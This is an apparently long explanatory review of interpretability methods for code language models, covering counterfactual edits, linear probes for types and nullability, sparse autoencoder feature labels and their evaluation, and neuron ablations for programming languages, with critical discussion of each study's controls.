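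Hints had mixed results. GPT-3.5 still failed to account for a swap of `any` and `all` after two worked examples. ChatGPT correctly explained the effect of swapping `len` and `print`, but over several turns it kept giving `print(len(x))` as the right answer. GPT-4 also started with the wrong answer, but gave the correct `len(print(x))` on its third attempt, after the user had questioned the first two. These are single conversations with old models. They show that a model can state a rule without following it when it writes code. This is consistent with either explanation, since a model might repeat a textbook account of assignment without being able to use it.

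Shuffling variable names hurt performance more than replacing them with random strings. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain this, since random strings look stranger, and the models were probably relying on what the names mean. When `len` and `print` are swapped, the most plausible explanation may be that models can track reassignment to some extent, but their association with the usual names influences their predictions more.

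Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested a version that, instead of exchanging familiar symbols, replaces them with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which the prompt's rules define. If the old meanings interfere, models should do better with the new symbols than with the exchanged ones. If models can't follow rules at all, both versions should be about equally hard. However, tokenizers split the rare characters into several tokens, which raised the median length of the human-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens. The researchers tested the effect of tokenization separately, and *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses new symbols that are each a single token.

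Two further controls would help with libraries. One is to add an equally strange line that makes no difference, such as one that swaps `any` and `all` before a function that uses neither. If accuracy falls as much as before, the strangeness explains the drop. The other is to find ordinary code that needs the same concept. After `from numpy import sum`, the name `sum` refers to NumPy's function instead of Python's built-in one, and it accepts an `axis` argument that the built-in lacks. Programmers do write this import, so a model's failure to use it is harder to attribute to strange code.

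### Deleted tokens are unusual too

The same objection applies to methods that remove parts of the input. A fragment such as `mItems.add();` is not a complete program, and a model may change its prediction because the remaining code looks odd rather than because an important cue is gone.

Wang and colleagues responded by retraining their models with such fragments included, so that the fragments were no longer unfamiliar, and then repeating the search. The wheat was the same as before for 92.5% to 97.3% of programs, whereas Sivand's explanations stayed the same for only 38% to 46%. This is good evidence that the wheat is not just a product of strange inputs, but the check is not fully independent. When two annotators agreed that a fragment fitted the original prediction, the researchers used that prediction as its label. This trained the models to make the same predictions from small fragments,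 and a fragment must preserve the original prediction to count as wheat.

Khati and colleagues retrained codeparrot-small on inputs with tokens missing at random. This makes its predictions on partial inputs more reliable, but the explanations apply to the retrained model, which may use different cues from the original.

Retraining is also impractical for large commercial models. An easier option is to replace a cue with another of the same kind instead of deleting it. Changing `import numpy as q` to `import pandas as q` leaves a normal-looking file. If the model then completes `q` with `.DataFrame` instead of `.zeros`, the name of the imported library caused the change.

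## Linear probes that read types from activations

Editing an import line can show that a completion depends on the library's name, but it doesn't show what the model computes between reading the name and choosing the next token. A linear probe examines one stage of that computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats probing mainly as a way to locate information inside a model.

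### Training a probe

To test whether a model's activations contain the type of the argument in a function call, a researcher needs many programs with such a call, each labelled with the argument's type. The researcher runs the model on every program and saves one activation from each, always from the same layer and position. In a fill-in-the-middle prompt, a good position is the marker that opens the middle, since it is the same in every prompt.

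The probe receives only the saved vectors and the labels. For an activation h, it computes

P(type | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

For eight types and CodeLlama-7B's activations of 4,096 numbers, W has eight rows of 4,096 weights and b has eight constants, for a total of 32,776 parameters. The probe scores each type by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching weight in that type's row, then adding up the results and the type's constant. If `str` scores 3, `int` scores 1 and the other six types score 0, the softmax gives `str` a probability of 0.70.

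Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the code model's parameters stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on programs not used in training, and repeats this for each layer. It is best to choose the layer on one set of programs and report its accuracy on another, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually slightly above that layer's true accuracy.

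The classifier is simple because a more powerful one might work out the type itself from the many traces of the program text that activations retain. Its success would then reveal little about what the model had computed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They probed ELMo, an early English language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every distinct word a random part of speech. If "dog" happened to become a preposition, it was a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure is

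selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. Its score on the random labels shows that even a linear probe could memorise a great deal. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

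The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

A probe that guesses among eight equally common code types (`bool`, `int`, `float`, `str`, and a list of each) is right 12.5% of the time. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang could assign a random type to each variable name, so that `count`, for example, is always labeled "list of strings". Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real types minus its accuracy on this control task. If the probe does no better than chance on the control task, selectivity can be at most 87.5 points, and a selectivity of 84 means 96.5% accuracy on the real types.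 Lower values are harder to interpret without the accuracy beside them. A selectivity of 35 could mean 47.5% accuracy with the control at chance, or 95% with the control at 60%.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the use of control accuracy to measure a probe's own ability to memorise. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so it also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the activations identify words very clearly.

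A control task also tests for only one shortcut, memorising arbitrary labels for words. It cannot detect a probe that relies on a cue correlated with the answer, such as the quotation marks around a string.

### Probe suites from 2021 to 2023

The earliest probing studies of code models did not ask what type of value a variable holds. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, made four tasks from Java methods and compared three code models with BERT, a model trained on English text. These are the accuracies in percent:

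| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 20.00 | 76.05 | 71.10 |
| A token's role in the syntax tree | 5.00 | 89.90 | 92.55 |
| Number of independent paths through the code | 10.00 | 42.65 | 46.70 |
| Presence of an invalid type | 50.00 | 86.85 | 97.20 |

BERT came close to the best code model on two tasks and beat all three code models on length. In the last task, the "invalid types" were misspelled type names, such as `flaot` for `float`. A model can detect an odd spelling without any information about types, which probably explains BERT's score of 86.85%. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) summarised the finding as one about "type validity", which suggests more than a spelling test can support. The code models still had an advantage on this task, where a GraphCodeBERT probe trained on 100 examples did better than a BERT probe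 trained on 10,000.

Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, extended the comparison to fifteen tasks and eight code models. Three of the eight did worse overall than BERT. The task closest to a type error replaced one keyword in some methods with another of the same kind, such as `double` with `int`, and the probe had to recognise the altered methods. The best code model scored 65.0% and BERT 61.5%, against 50% for guessing. Training on code made a much larger difference when the probe had to sort keywords and symbols into categories. The test used keywords missing from the probe's training data, so the probe might have to recognise `float` as a basic type after learning from `int` and `double`. The best code model scored 79.2% on this task and BERT 54.0%.

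*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) added baselines that used only simple facts about the input, such as how often each token occurs. Code models beat BERT on six of eight tasks. On the other two, judging readability and judging whether a solution to a programming problem was correct, all the models were close to the simple baseline. Some baselines were strong. Karmakar and Robbes point out that in the task about undeclared variables, always answering "declared" was right about 90% of the time.

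Later work probes for what programs do. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for instance, uses a model's activations on the prompt alone to predict whether the code it writes will be correct. Such a probe might partly detect how difficult the problem is.

### One program in three versions

Gorgone and Carcassi probed for types directly. They generated 90,000 programs in Java, 90,000 in Python with type annotations and 90,000 in Python without them. The three sets implement the same underlying programs, but each has its own random variable names and values. Every program defines two functions and calls one of them, with part of the function's name missing. A simple program of this kind, without annotations, looks like this:

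```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(words):
    return len(words)

n = 482
y = f_____(n)
```

The missing letter is `a`, because `n` is a number and `len` does not accept numbers. The Java version states the types:

```java
static int f_a(int x) { return x + 1; }
static int f_b(String s) { return s.length(); }
// ...
int n = 51;
int y = f_____(n);
```

The researchers ran these programs through SantaCoder-1.1B and CodeLlama-7B and saved the activation at the fill-in-the-middle marker. At every layer, they trained separate probes to predict which of the two functions belongs in the gap, what type the argument has, and what type the call returns. The two type probes cover the eight types described above. Guessing the function gives 50% accuracy, so the maximum selectivity for that probe is 50 points.

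In their control task, Gorgone and Carcassi gave random labels to individual examples, instead of giving all occurrences of a word the same label as Hewitt and Liang did. A probe cannot learn anything from such labels that would help with a new program, so its control accuracy stays close to chance, as Gorgone and Carcassi report. Selectivity in this study is therefore little more than accuracy minus the chance level. They consider this a reasonable approximation because the names and values are random. That randomness does make it hard for a probe to succeed by memorising particular words, but the control would not detect such memorisation.

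The published figures for CodeLlama come from a corrected run. In the original set-up, the tokenizer split the fill-in-the-middle marker into four ordinary tokens, so the model did not receive the signal it had learned to respond to. The researchers found the mistake after reviewers suggested that tokenization might be a problem, and fixing it improved CodeLlama's probe accuracy. A badly formed prompt can cause a weak probe result, just as it can cause a trigger example to fail.

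These are the selectivities for the argument's type and the result's type, at the best layer for each probe:

| Trained on | Tested on | CodeLlama, argument | SantaCoder, argument | CodeLlama, result | SantaCoder, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 | 91 | 83 |
| Java | Annotated Python | 77 | 68 | 45 | 70 |
| Java | Unannotated Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| Annotated Python | Java | 61 | 48 | 84 | 77 |
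| Annotated Python | Annotated Python | 86 | 86 | 83 | 79 |
| Annotated Python | Unannotated Python | 82 | 73 | 20 | 17 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Unannotated Python | Annotated Python | 83 | 86 | 74 | 54 |
| Unannotated Python | Unannotated Python | 84 | 85 | 44 | 40 |

One selectivity value, 91, is above the stated range, which ends at 87.5. It is possible only if the control probe scored 9% or less, which is below chance. The value may contain an error, but the accuracy used to calculate it must still have been very high.

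When training and test programs come from the same set, a linear probe can read the argument's type almost perfectly, even in Python without type annotations. Probes work best near the middle of each network, at layers 11 to 13 of 24 in SantaCoder and layer 16 of 32 in CodeLlama.

Probes also work across languages. A CodeLlama probe trained on Java reaches 73 on Python code without type annotations. Gorgone and Carcassi give more weight to transfer from Python to Java, because a probe trained on unannotated Python cannot have learned to rely on written types. Such a probe reaches 47 on Java for CodeLlama and 73 for SantaCoder, so whatever it detects in Python has a counterpart in the activations for Java.

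### Knowing the argument without the function

Results for the choice of function depend heavily on whether the program states its types. When the training and test programs come from the same set, CodeLlama's selectivity is 50 for Java, the maximum possible, and 47 for annotated Python, but only 12 for unannotated Python. SantaCoder's figures are 47, 43 and 4.

In unannotated Python, a probe on CodeLlama identifies the argument's type 96.5% of the time but the right function only about 62% of the time. To find the function, the model has to infer from `x + 1` and `len(words)` what each function accepts, and then compare that with the argument. In Java, both types are written in the code, so matching the word `int` in one place with `int` in another is enough. The most likely obstacle is therefore inferring types from the function bodies, as in the palindrome function, where the type of `s`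 follows from what the code does with it. The high scores for argument types are weak evidence of that ability, because in programs like the example the argument's type is clear from the value assigned to it.

The low score may have other causes. In Python, `x + 1` works for both integers and floating-point numbers, so if one function was meant for integers and the other for floating-point numbers, the unannotated program may not show which one is correct. The model may also have chosen a function but represented that choice in a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing the probe with the model's own completions would help test this, but Gorgone and Carcassi report only probe results. The low score would reflect a weakness of the probe if CodeLlama filled the gap correctly in 90% of the unannotated programs, but it would be a fair picture of the model if CodeLlama was right in about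 60%.

### Uneven transfer for result types

In unannotated Python, the result's type has a selectivity of 44 for CodeLlama, an accuracy of about 56.5%. That is far above 12.5%, but a probe could get there without any information about which function is correct. Suppose it can read the return types of both functions and picks one of them at random. It picks the right function half the time. When it picks the wrong one, the two return types still coincide in one case out of eight, assuming that they are independent and evenly spread:

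½ + ½ × ⅛ = 56.25%

This corresponds to a selectivity of 43.75, slightly higher than SantaCoder's 40. So these scores are not good evidence that either model computed the type of `f_a(n)` by applying the function to its argument.

The scores for Java and annotated Python are much higher, but in both the type is written just before the gap. The Java line begins `int y =`, and the annotated Python line has the form `y: int =`. A probe can succeed if the model has only carried that word forward to the marker. This explains most of the uneven transfer. A CodeLlama probe trained on annotated Python scores 84 on Java, because both state the result's type in nearly the same words. A probe trained on Java scores 4 on unannotated Python, which has no such word to carry forward.

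The CodeLlama probe trained on unannotated Python scores 44 on unannotated Python but 74 on annotated Python. Its training data contained no annotations, so it can't have learned to detect them. Its higher score on annotated code suggests that a written type and a type inferred from code affect the activations in similar ways. Gorgone and Carcassi draw the same conclusion, and this comparison supports it better than the score of 84 does.

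### Names that state the wrong type

In another test, the researchers renamed every variable and function after a wrong type. An integer variable might become `var_str`, and a function that returns a string might become `f_bool`. On unannotated Python, CodeLlama's selectivity for argument types fell from 84 to 61, so accuracy went from about 96.5% to 73.5%. The selectivity of SantaCoder, the smaller model, fell only from 85 to 76.

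The names were always wrong, so accuracy would have been close to zero if the probes had followed only the names. The activations must contain other evidence about the type. But misleading names also lowered selectivity where the correct type was written in the program. In Java, it fell from 87 to 74 for CodeLlama and from 87 to 71 for SantaCoder.

The errors suggest that the wrong names blur similar types together more than they replace the true type with the name's type. Each wrong name was drawn at random from the other seven types, so a probe that sometimes followed the names would spread its errors evenly over those types. Instead, SantaCoder's probe often mistook integers for floating-point numbers, CodeLlama's did the reverse, and both confused different kinds of list. Strings remained comparatively easy to identify. A set of programs with equally odd but neutral names, such as `var_qxz`,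 would show how much of the fall has to do with types.

Selectivity under misleading names was worst in the late layers, possibly because these layers prepare the next token, which in this test is part of a function name containing the wrong type.

### A type or a pair of quotation marks

In the example program, a reader can tell the type of `n` from the literal, which is the value written after the equals sign. Digits mean an integer, digits with a point mean a floating-point number, quotation marks mean a string, and `True` or `False` means a Boolean. Square brackets around any of these mean a list. A short rule based on the literal's characters could identify all eight types without error. A probe with 96.5% accuracy might be reading a trace of those characters at the marker.

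Literals are much better evidence of type than names, since quotation marks make a value a string. A model can therefore correctly use quotation marks to identify strings. But "the argument was written with quotation marks" is narrower than "the argument is a string", because programs also build strings in other ways.

Most of the study's controls do not separate these two possibilities. Random values prevent a probe from memorising that 482 is an integer, but every random integer still consists of digits. Misleading names do not change the literals, so the remaining selectivity of 61 could come entirely from the literals. The control task with random labels does not separate the possibilities either, because the form of a literal is unrelated to a random label.

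The tests across languages partly address this problem. A list of strings is `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java, so a probe that depended on square brackets would fail on Java lists. But quotation marks and digits look the same in both languages, so correct answers for lists are more informative than correct answers for strings or integers. An overall selectivity of 47 or 73 combines the results for these types.

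A more direct test would use arguments whose text points to the wrong type:

```python
n = len("cat")
m = str(482)
```

Here `n` is an integer although the line contains quotation marks, and `m` is a string although the line contains digits. A probe that relies on literals should get both wrong. These examples are imperfect because the word `str` reveals the type and `len` nearly always returns an integer. A better test would produce the value with a neutrally named function defined earlier in the program, so that the type depends on what the function does.

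*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses stricter controls in a simpler setting. The researchers trained small models on sequences of two kinds of bracket and probed for which kind was open at a given point. A classifier that saw only the current token was right 49.56% of the time, and one that saw only the position was right 49.85% of the time, so neither cue helped. A classifier that saw the counts of each bracket so far reached 75.47%. The researchers therefore also tested their probes on sequences matched for those counts and for the last four tokens, so that these cues could not give the answer.

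For types, the equivalent would be pairs of programs with the same tokens near the call but different argument types. A classifier trained on token counts from the program text, like the baselines of Troshin and Chirkova, would show how well types can be predicted without the code model. Another useful comparison is a copy of the code model with random parameters, because even an untrained network passes some information from earlier positions to later ones, and a probe may be able to read types from that information.

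Until someone runs such tests, the safest reading of the argument-type results is that both models carry enough information from the argument to the marker to identify the argument's type. That information may reflect only how the value was written. Experiments that change the activations are needed to test whether the models use it to choose a function.

### Values that may be None

Some properties have no characteristic spelling, and nullability is one of them. A value is nullable if it may turn out to be `None`, Python's way of representing a missing value:

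```python
def first_long(words):
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > 8:
            return w
    return None

hit = first_long(names)
```

The variable `hit` holds a string if the list contains a long word, and `None` if it doesn't. Calling `hit.upper()` on `None` would crash, so a careful programmer checks for `None` first. The last line doesn't show that this check is needed, so a model has to use information about what `first_long` can return.

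Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025), in *How Language Models Understand Nullability*, tested this property with completions before they looked for it in activations. They wrote fifteen programs that use nullable values and had models of various sizes and stages of training complete them. Testing a model at different stages of training requires intermediate copies, which most developers do not release. Pythia, a family of open models, is an exception. Each Pythia model comes in 154 copies, from before the first training step to step 143,000 (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024).

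The completions showed that models learn to handle nullability within a small stretch of code before they can follow it through a whole program. They can first use nearby evidence, such as an annotation on a parameter of the same function, and only later track a `None` that one function returns and that matters elsewhere, as with `hit`. Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern note that models at the earlier stage already satisfy many requirements of Python's type checker. This standard is lower than it sounds, because if `first_long` has no annotations, a checker may treat its result as `Any` and accept `hit.upper()`.

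They then trained a probe to predict whether a variable is nullable at each point where a program reads it. The results suggest that models develop an internal representation of nullability as they get larger and train for longer. They also used the probe to label each variable in a program by whether the activations indicated a nullable value.

Larger models and longer training improve results on both measures. This is modest evidence that the probe reads information the models use. Most abilities improve with size and training, however, so two unrelated ones would show the same trend. The completion scores are also coarse, because each of the fifteen programs is worth 6.7 percentage points.

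To complete a program correctly, a model must recognise that a value may be missing and also write suitable code, such as `if hit is not None:`. A weak model could fail to write the code even if its activations contain the right information, so a probe can succeed where the completion fails. Conversely, a model may write a check for `None` just because such checks are so common in Python, without having followed the value through the program.

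The completions also separate local cases from those that span several functions, while the probe classifies each use of a variable as nullable or not. A high average for the probe could come mostly from easy cases, such as variables with `None` or `Optional` nearby. Comparing the two measures program by program would be more informative. If the probe marks `hit` as nullable and the model still writes `hit.upper()`, the information was present but did not lead the model to write the check.

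## Neurons and features described by the inputs that activate them

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a property, such as a type, and looks for it in the activations. A researcher can instead start with one unit in the model, run a large collection of text through the model, and save the passages on which the unit is most active. These passages are called the unit's activating examples. If they have something in common, such as containing Python import lines, the researcher uses that as the unit's label.

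The label a unit gets depends on the collection of text searched for examples. Suppose a unit responds to any words joined by dots. In a collection of Python files, its strongest examples would be names like `numpy.linalg`, and it would look like a unit for modules. Its strongest examples in a collection of news pages would be web addresses.

### Why single neurons are hard to name

The most obvious unit to examine is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, note that neurons usually respond in seemingly unrelated contexts, which makes most of them hard to label.

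Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the common explanation, called superposition: a model represents more properties than its activations have separate directions, so the properties have to overlap. In an invented model with only two neurons, three topics might produce these activations:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy code | 1 | 0 |
| French text | 0 | 1 |
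| Recipes | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1's activating examples would include both NumPy code and recipes, which are unrelated. This still works well for the model because mix-ups are rare. For example, the model would mistake a French article about NumPy for a recipe, but there are few such articles.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate overlapping properties. It learns from the saved activations of a model whose own parameters stay fixed. For an activation x, it computes

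z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list of numbers, z. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild x from the few numbers that remain. Each position in z is a feature, and its row in W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. In the classic design, training minimises

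‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features. In the invented model, a recipe produces the activation (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild it from a NumPy feature and a French feature, each at 0.7, for a penalty of 1.4λ. A separate recipe feature could rebuild the activation alone at a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the recipe feature, which is also easier to label. Some newer designs drop the penalty. Paulo and Belrose, for example, instead kept only the 32 strongest features for each activation.

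Neurons are part of the model, whereas features are part of the autoencoder. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe features as learned approximations of the model. A feature with a clear label may therefore not match anything the model uses in its computation.

### One label and its examples

AxBench is a benchmark for methods that detect or control concepts inside language models. On one of its web pages, Stanford NLP lists 49 short texts under the concept "references to programming packages and methods". The texts come in a top group and seven numbered intervals. The page does not define the intervals, but displays of this kind usually run from strong activation to weak, and the contents fit that order:

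| Group | Texts | Name Python | Contain the word "import" | One of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 9 | 0 | A request for a `Car` class |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | A request for a function that finds the area of a circle |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A request for an array, answered with a NumPy import |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A request to rate sentiment, answered with `import nltk` |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A request to "import the necessary libraries" and optimise a beam |
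| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | A question about which city is the Silicon Valley of India |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | A question about what an adverb is |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A question about how many wheels a bicycle has |

The label does not describe even the strongest examples well. All nine are requests for Python code, and none names a package. Imports appear only in intervals 2 to 4. Judging by the top group alone, "requests for Python code" would be a better label, and it would fit 28 of the first 29 texts. It would fail in interval 5, which has two questions about *Game of Thrones* and one about Cockney rhyming slang. It would also fail in the last two intervals, where no text is about programming.

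How much this matters depends on the activation values, which the page does not give. If they are close to zero from interval 5 onwards, the unit separates Python requests from other text quite well, but if they are substantial there, it responds to a lot of text unrelated to Python. The number of texts in each interval is a poor measure of how common such texts are, because the page includes about the same number from each.

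The label seems to come from a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, has exactly the same wording for that feature, written by GPT-4o-mini. According to the AxBench documentation, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, the benchmark takes labels of this kind, generates texts for each one, and can use these texts to train a new direction for the concept. The documentation lists the web pages among the results of that training. The 49 texts therefore probably belong to a direction that researchers trained to fit the label, rather than to the original feature. If so, the training produced something closer to "Python request" than to "package", perhaps because the two often occur together in the generated texts.

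Another page from Stanford NLP has the label "patterns or structures related to code or data definitions". Four of the nine texts with the strongest activations are arithmetic word problems, including one about how many more jeans than scarves a shop has, and a fifth asks about speed and velocity. Imports of pandas and scikit-learn appear only in later intervals. The top group alone casts doubt on this label, whereas the problem with the Python unit becomes clear only further down its page.

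### Different labels for the same feature

Language models now write most labels, and their labels for the same feature can differ. Neuronpedia lists three labels for one feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote "technical terms and references related to programming and software development". Two Gemini models, using a different procedure, wrote "The beginning of Java packages" and "package declarations and semicolons". None of the three labels has a score on the site.

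A few short inputs could help to choose between these labels. The feature should be active on `import numpy as np` if the broad label is right, but not if either narrow one is. A Java line such as `package com.example;` fits all three labels, and an ordinary Java statement that ends in a semicolon would help to separate the two narrow ones. The inputs should include some that the label being tested rules out, because a feature that is active on everything would pass a test made only of inputs that fit.

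### Is the feature active on similar texts?

Activating examples show where a feature is active, but they leave out similar texts on which it is not. To measure how often this happens, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating examples for each feature and asked it to write ten new texts like them. They call the share of new texts on which the feature was active its sensitivity. They did not show GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so a bad label could not lower the score.

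Tian and colleagues applied the test to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as easy to interpret, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. They conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", though "many" is a strong word for 6%. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. With ten independent texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.8 would still score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 lowest scores are stronger evidence of poor sensitivity.

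On the other hand, the true share of insensitive features could be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and features that stopped responding to shortened examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining features may be simpler than average.

GPT-4.1-mini might have misinterpreted the examples. To check, Tian and colleagues gave human judges 62 of the new texts on which a feature had stayed inactive, mixed with real activating examples. The judges rated 79% of the new texts and 83% of the real ones as indistinguishable from the feature's examples. This suggests that, at least for easily interpreted features, a low score usually means that the feature stays inactive on texts it would be expected to cover.

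One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for Python imports and another for NumPy. On `import numpy as np`, training penalizes activating both features more than activating only the NumPy one, so the general feature may stay at zero. Its activating examples would all be imports, and a researcher would have no reason to suspect that it misses the most common import. Wider autoencoders, which have room for more specific features, also had lower average sensitivity.

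### Finding the intruder

The sensitivity test cannot detect the opposite fault, activity on unrelated texts. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test comes closer to detecting this. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the test covers every tenth in turn, so weak examples count as much as strong ones.

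The researchers acted as the human judges for 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated closely with the human scores (0.85) but were usually somewhat lower. These results are encouraging for such a small model, but the researchers may be unusually good at a test they built themselves.

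In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, could only guess which text that was and would be right about 20% of the time. It picked out the weakest example among four of the strongest 51% of the time. This suggests that for many features the weak examples look different from the strong ones, as they do on the AxBench page. That difference is not a defect if the feature measures a degree of something, such as how technical a text is, as some of these features may.

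The intruder test does not involve a label, so a mislabeled feature can still pass it. Four requests for Python classes would be easy to tell from a random text, whether the feature is labeled "Python requests" or "programming packages".

### What happens without the feature

A label could pass both tests and still describe only when a feature is active. Liu and Deng object that labels based on activating examples are correlational, because they do not describe how suppressing the feature would change the model's output.

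Liu and Deng instead start with the autoencoder's parameters. They multiply a feature's decoder row by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into logits, to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes forms of "your" in several languages. With the thresholds they chose, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens.

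Liu and Deng then set single features to zero while the model ran. Removing a feature with a coherent group changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a similarly strong comparison feature without such a group changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. This is good evidence that the coherent features affect their main tokens. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active, so the result may not apply to weaker activations.

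Better labels can also make features more useful. In AxBench's original tests, sparse autoencoder features worked poorly for steering, or pushing a model's output towards a concept by changing its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervised data to choose and label features, and came close to the performance of the benchmark's reference method, a form of fine-tuning. The poor original results may therefore be partly due to how the features were chosen and labelled.

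### Neurons for programming languages

Some researchers start with a category and look for the neurons that respond to it. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, did this for eleven programming languages and English in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often each neuron was active on text in each language, scaled these rates so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy

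H = −Σ p_z log p_z

where p_z is the scaled rate for language z. With two languages, a neuron that is equally active on both has an entropy of 0.69. If nine-tenths of its activity is on Python, the entropy is 0.33. Neurons with very low entropy are candidates for language-specific neurons.

The researchers then zeroed about 400 neurons per language and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the real text. In Llama 3.1, zeroing a language's neurons mostly affected perplexity on that language. The method worked poorly for Java and C#, whose programs produce activations similar to those for several other languages. In CodeLlama, the effects were small and only English had clearly separate neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's heavy training on code led it to share neurons between languages, but they did not test this.

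*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) tested the entropy method on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the neurons it picked out and checking whether the model could still solve programming problems. The method did badly, as removing 1,693 supposed Java neurons raised the Java score from 49.39% to 51.51%. Perplexity can register small changes in probability that do not affect whether a program works, so this result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to.

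Yin and colleagues therefore developed a score that also takes into account how much a neuron matters to the prediction:

score of neuron n for language L = average of |a| × |∂loss/∂a| over code in L

Here a is the neuron's activation, and the second factor estimates how much a small change in it would affect the model's error. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. Removing 2,549 C++ neurons chosen by entropy lowered the model's C++ score from 47.56% to 45.85%, while removing 2,290 chosen by the new neuron score lowered it to 6.71%. A neuron can be active almost only on C++ and still contribute little to writing it, which is also a reason to be cautious about labels based on activating examples.

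These are the percentages of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in up to three attempts, with different neurons set to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.34 | 40.85 | 49.39 | 47.56 | 34.76 |
| 4,656 for Python | 7.93 | 9.15 | 36.58 | 29.26 | 26.83 |
| 4,656 at random | 37.80 | 37.20 | 40.24 | 36.59 | 31.10 |
| 1,008 for Java | 45.12 | 45.73 | 27.44 | 43.29 | 35.32 |
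| 1,008 at random | 45.73 | 36.59 | 51.22 | 35.98 | 27.44 |
| 315 for Go | 44.51 | 43.90 | 49.39 | 38.41 | 4.27 |
| 315 at random | 48.17 | 42.68 | 53.66 | 42.68 | 32.93 |

The clearest case is Go, where 315 neurons, about 0.02% of the total, account for nearly all of the model's ability to write the language. Removing them barely affects three of the other four languages. The name "Python neurons" is misleading, because removing those neurons reduces the JavaScript score by 77.6%, almost as much as it reduces the Python score.

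The random rows are a useful control, but they are noisy. Removing 1,008 random neurons lowered the C++ score by more than 11 points and slightly raised the Java score, so small differences in the table mean little. The control is also lenient, because the score used to select neurons favours strongly active ones, and random neurons may be much less active. Random neurons with similar activity would make a fairer comparison.

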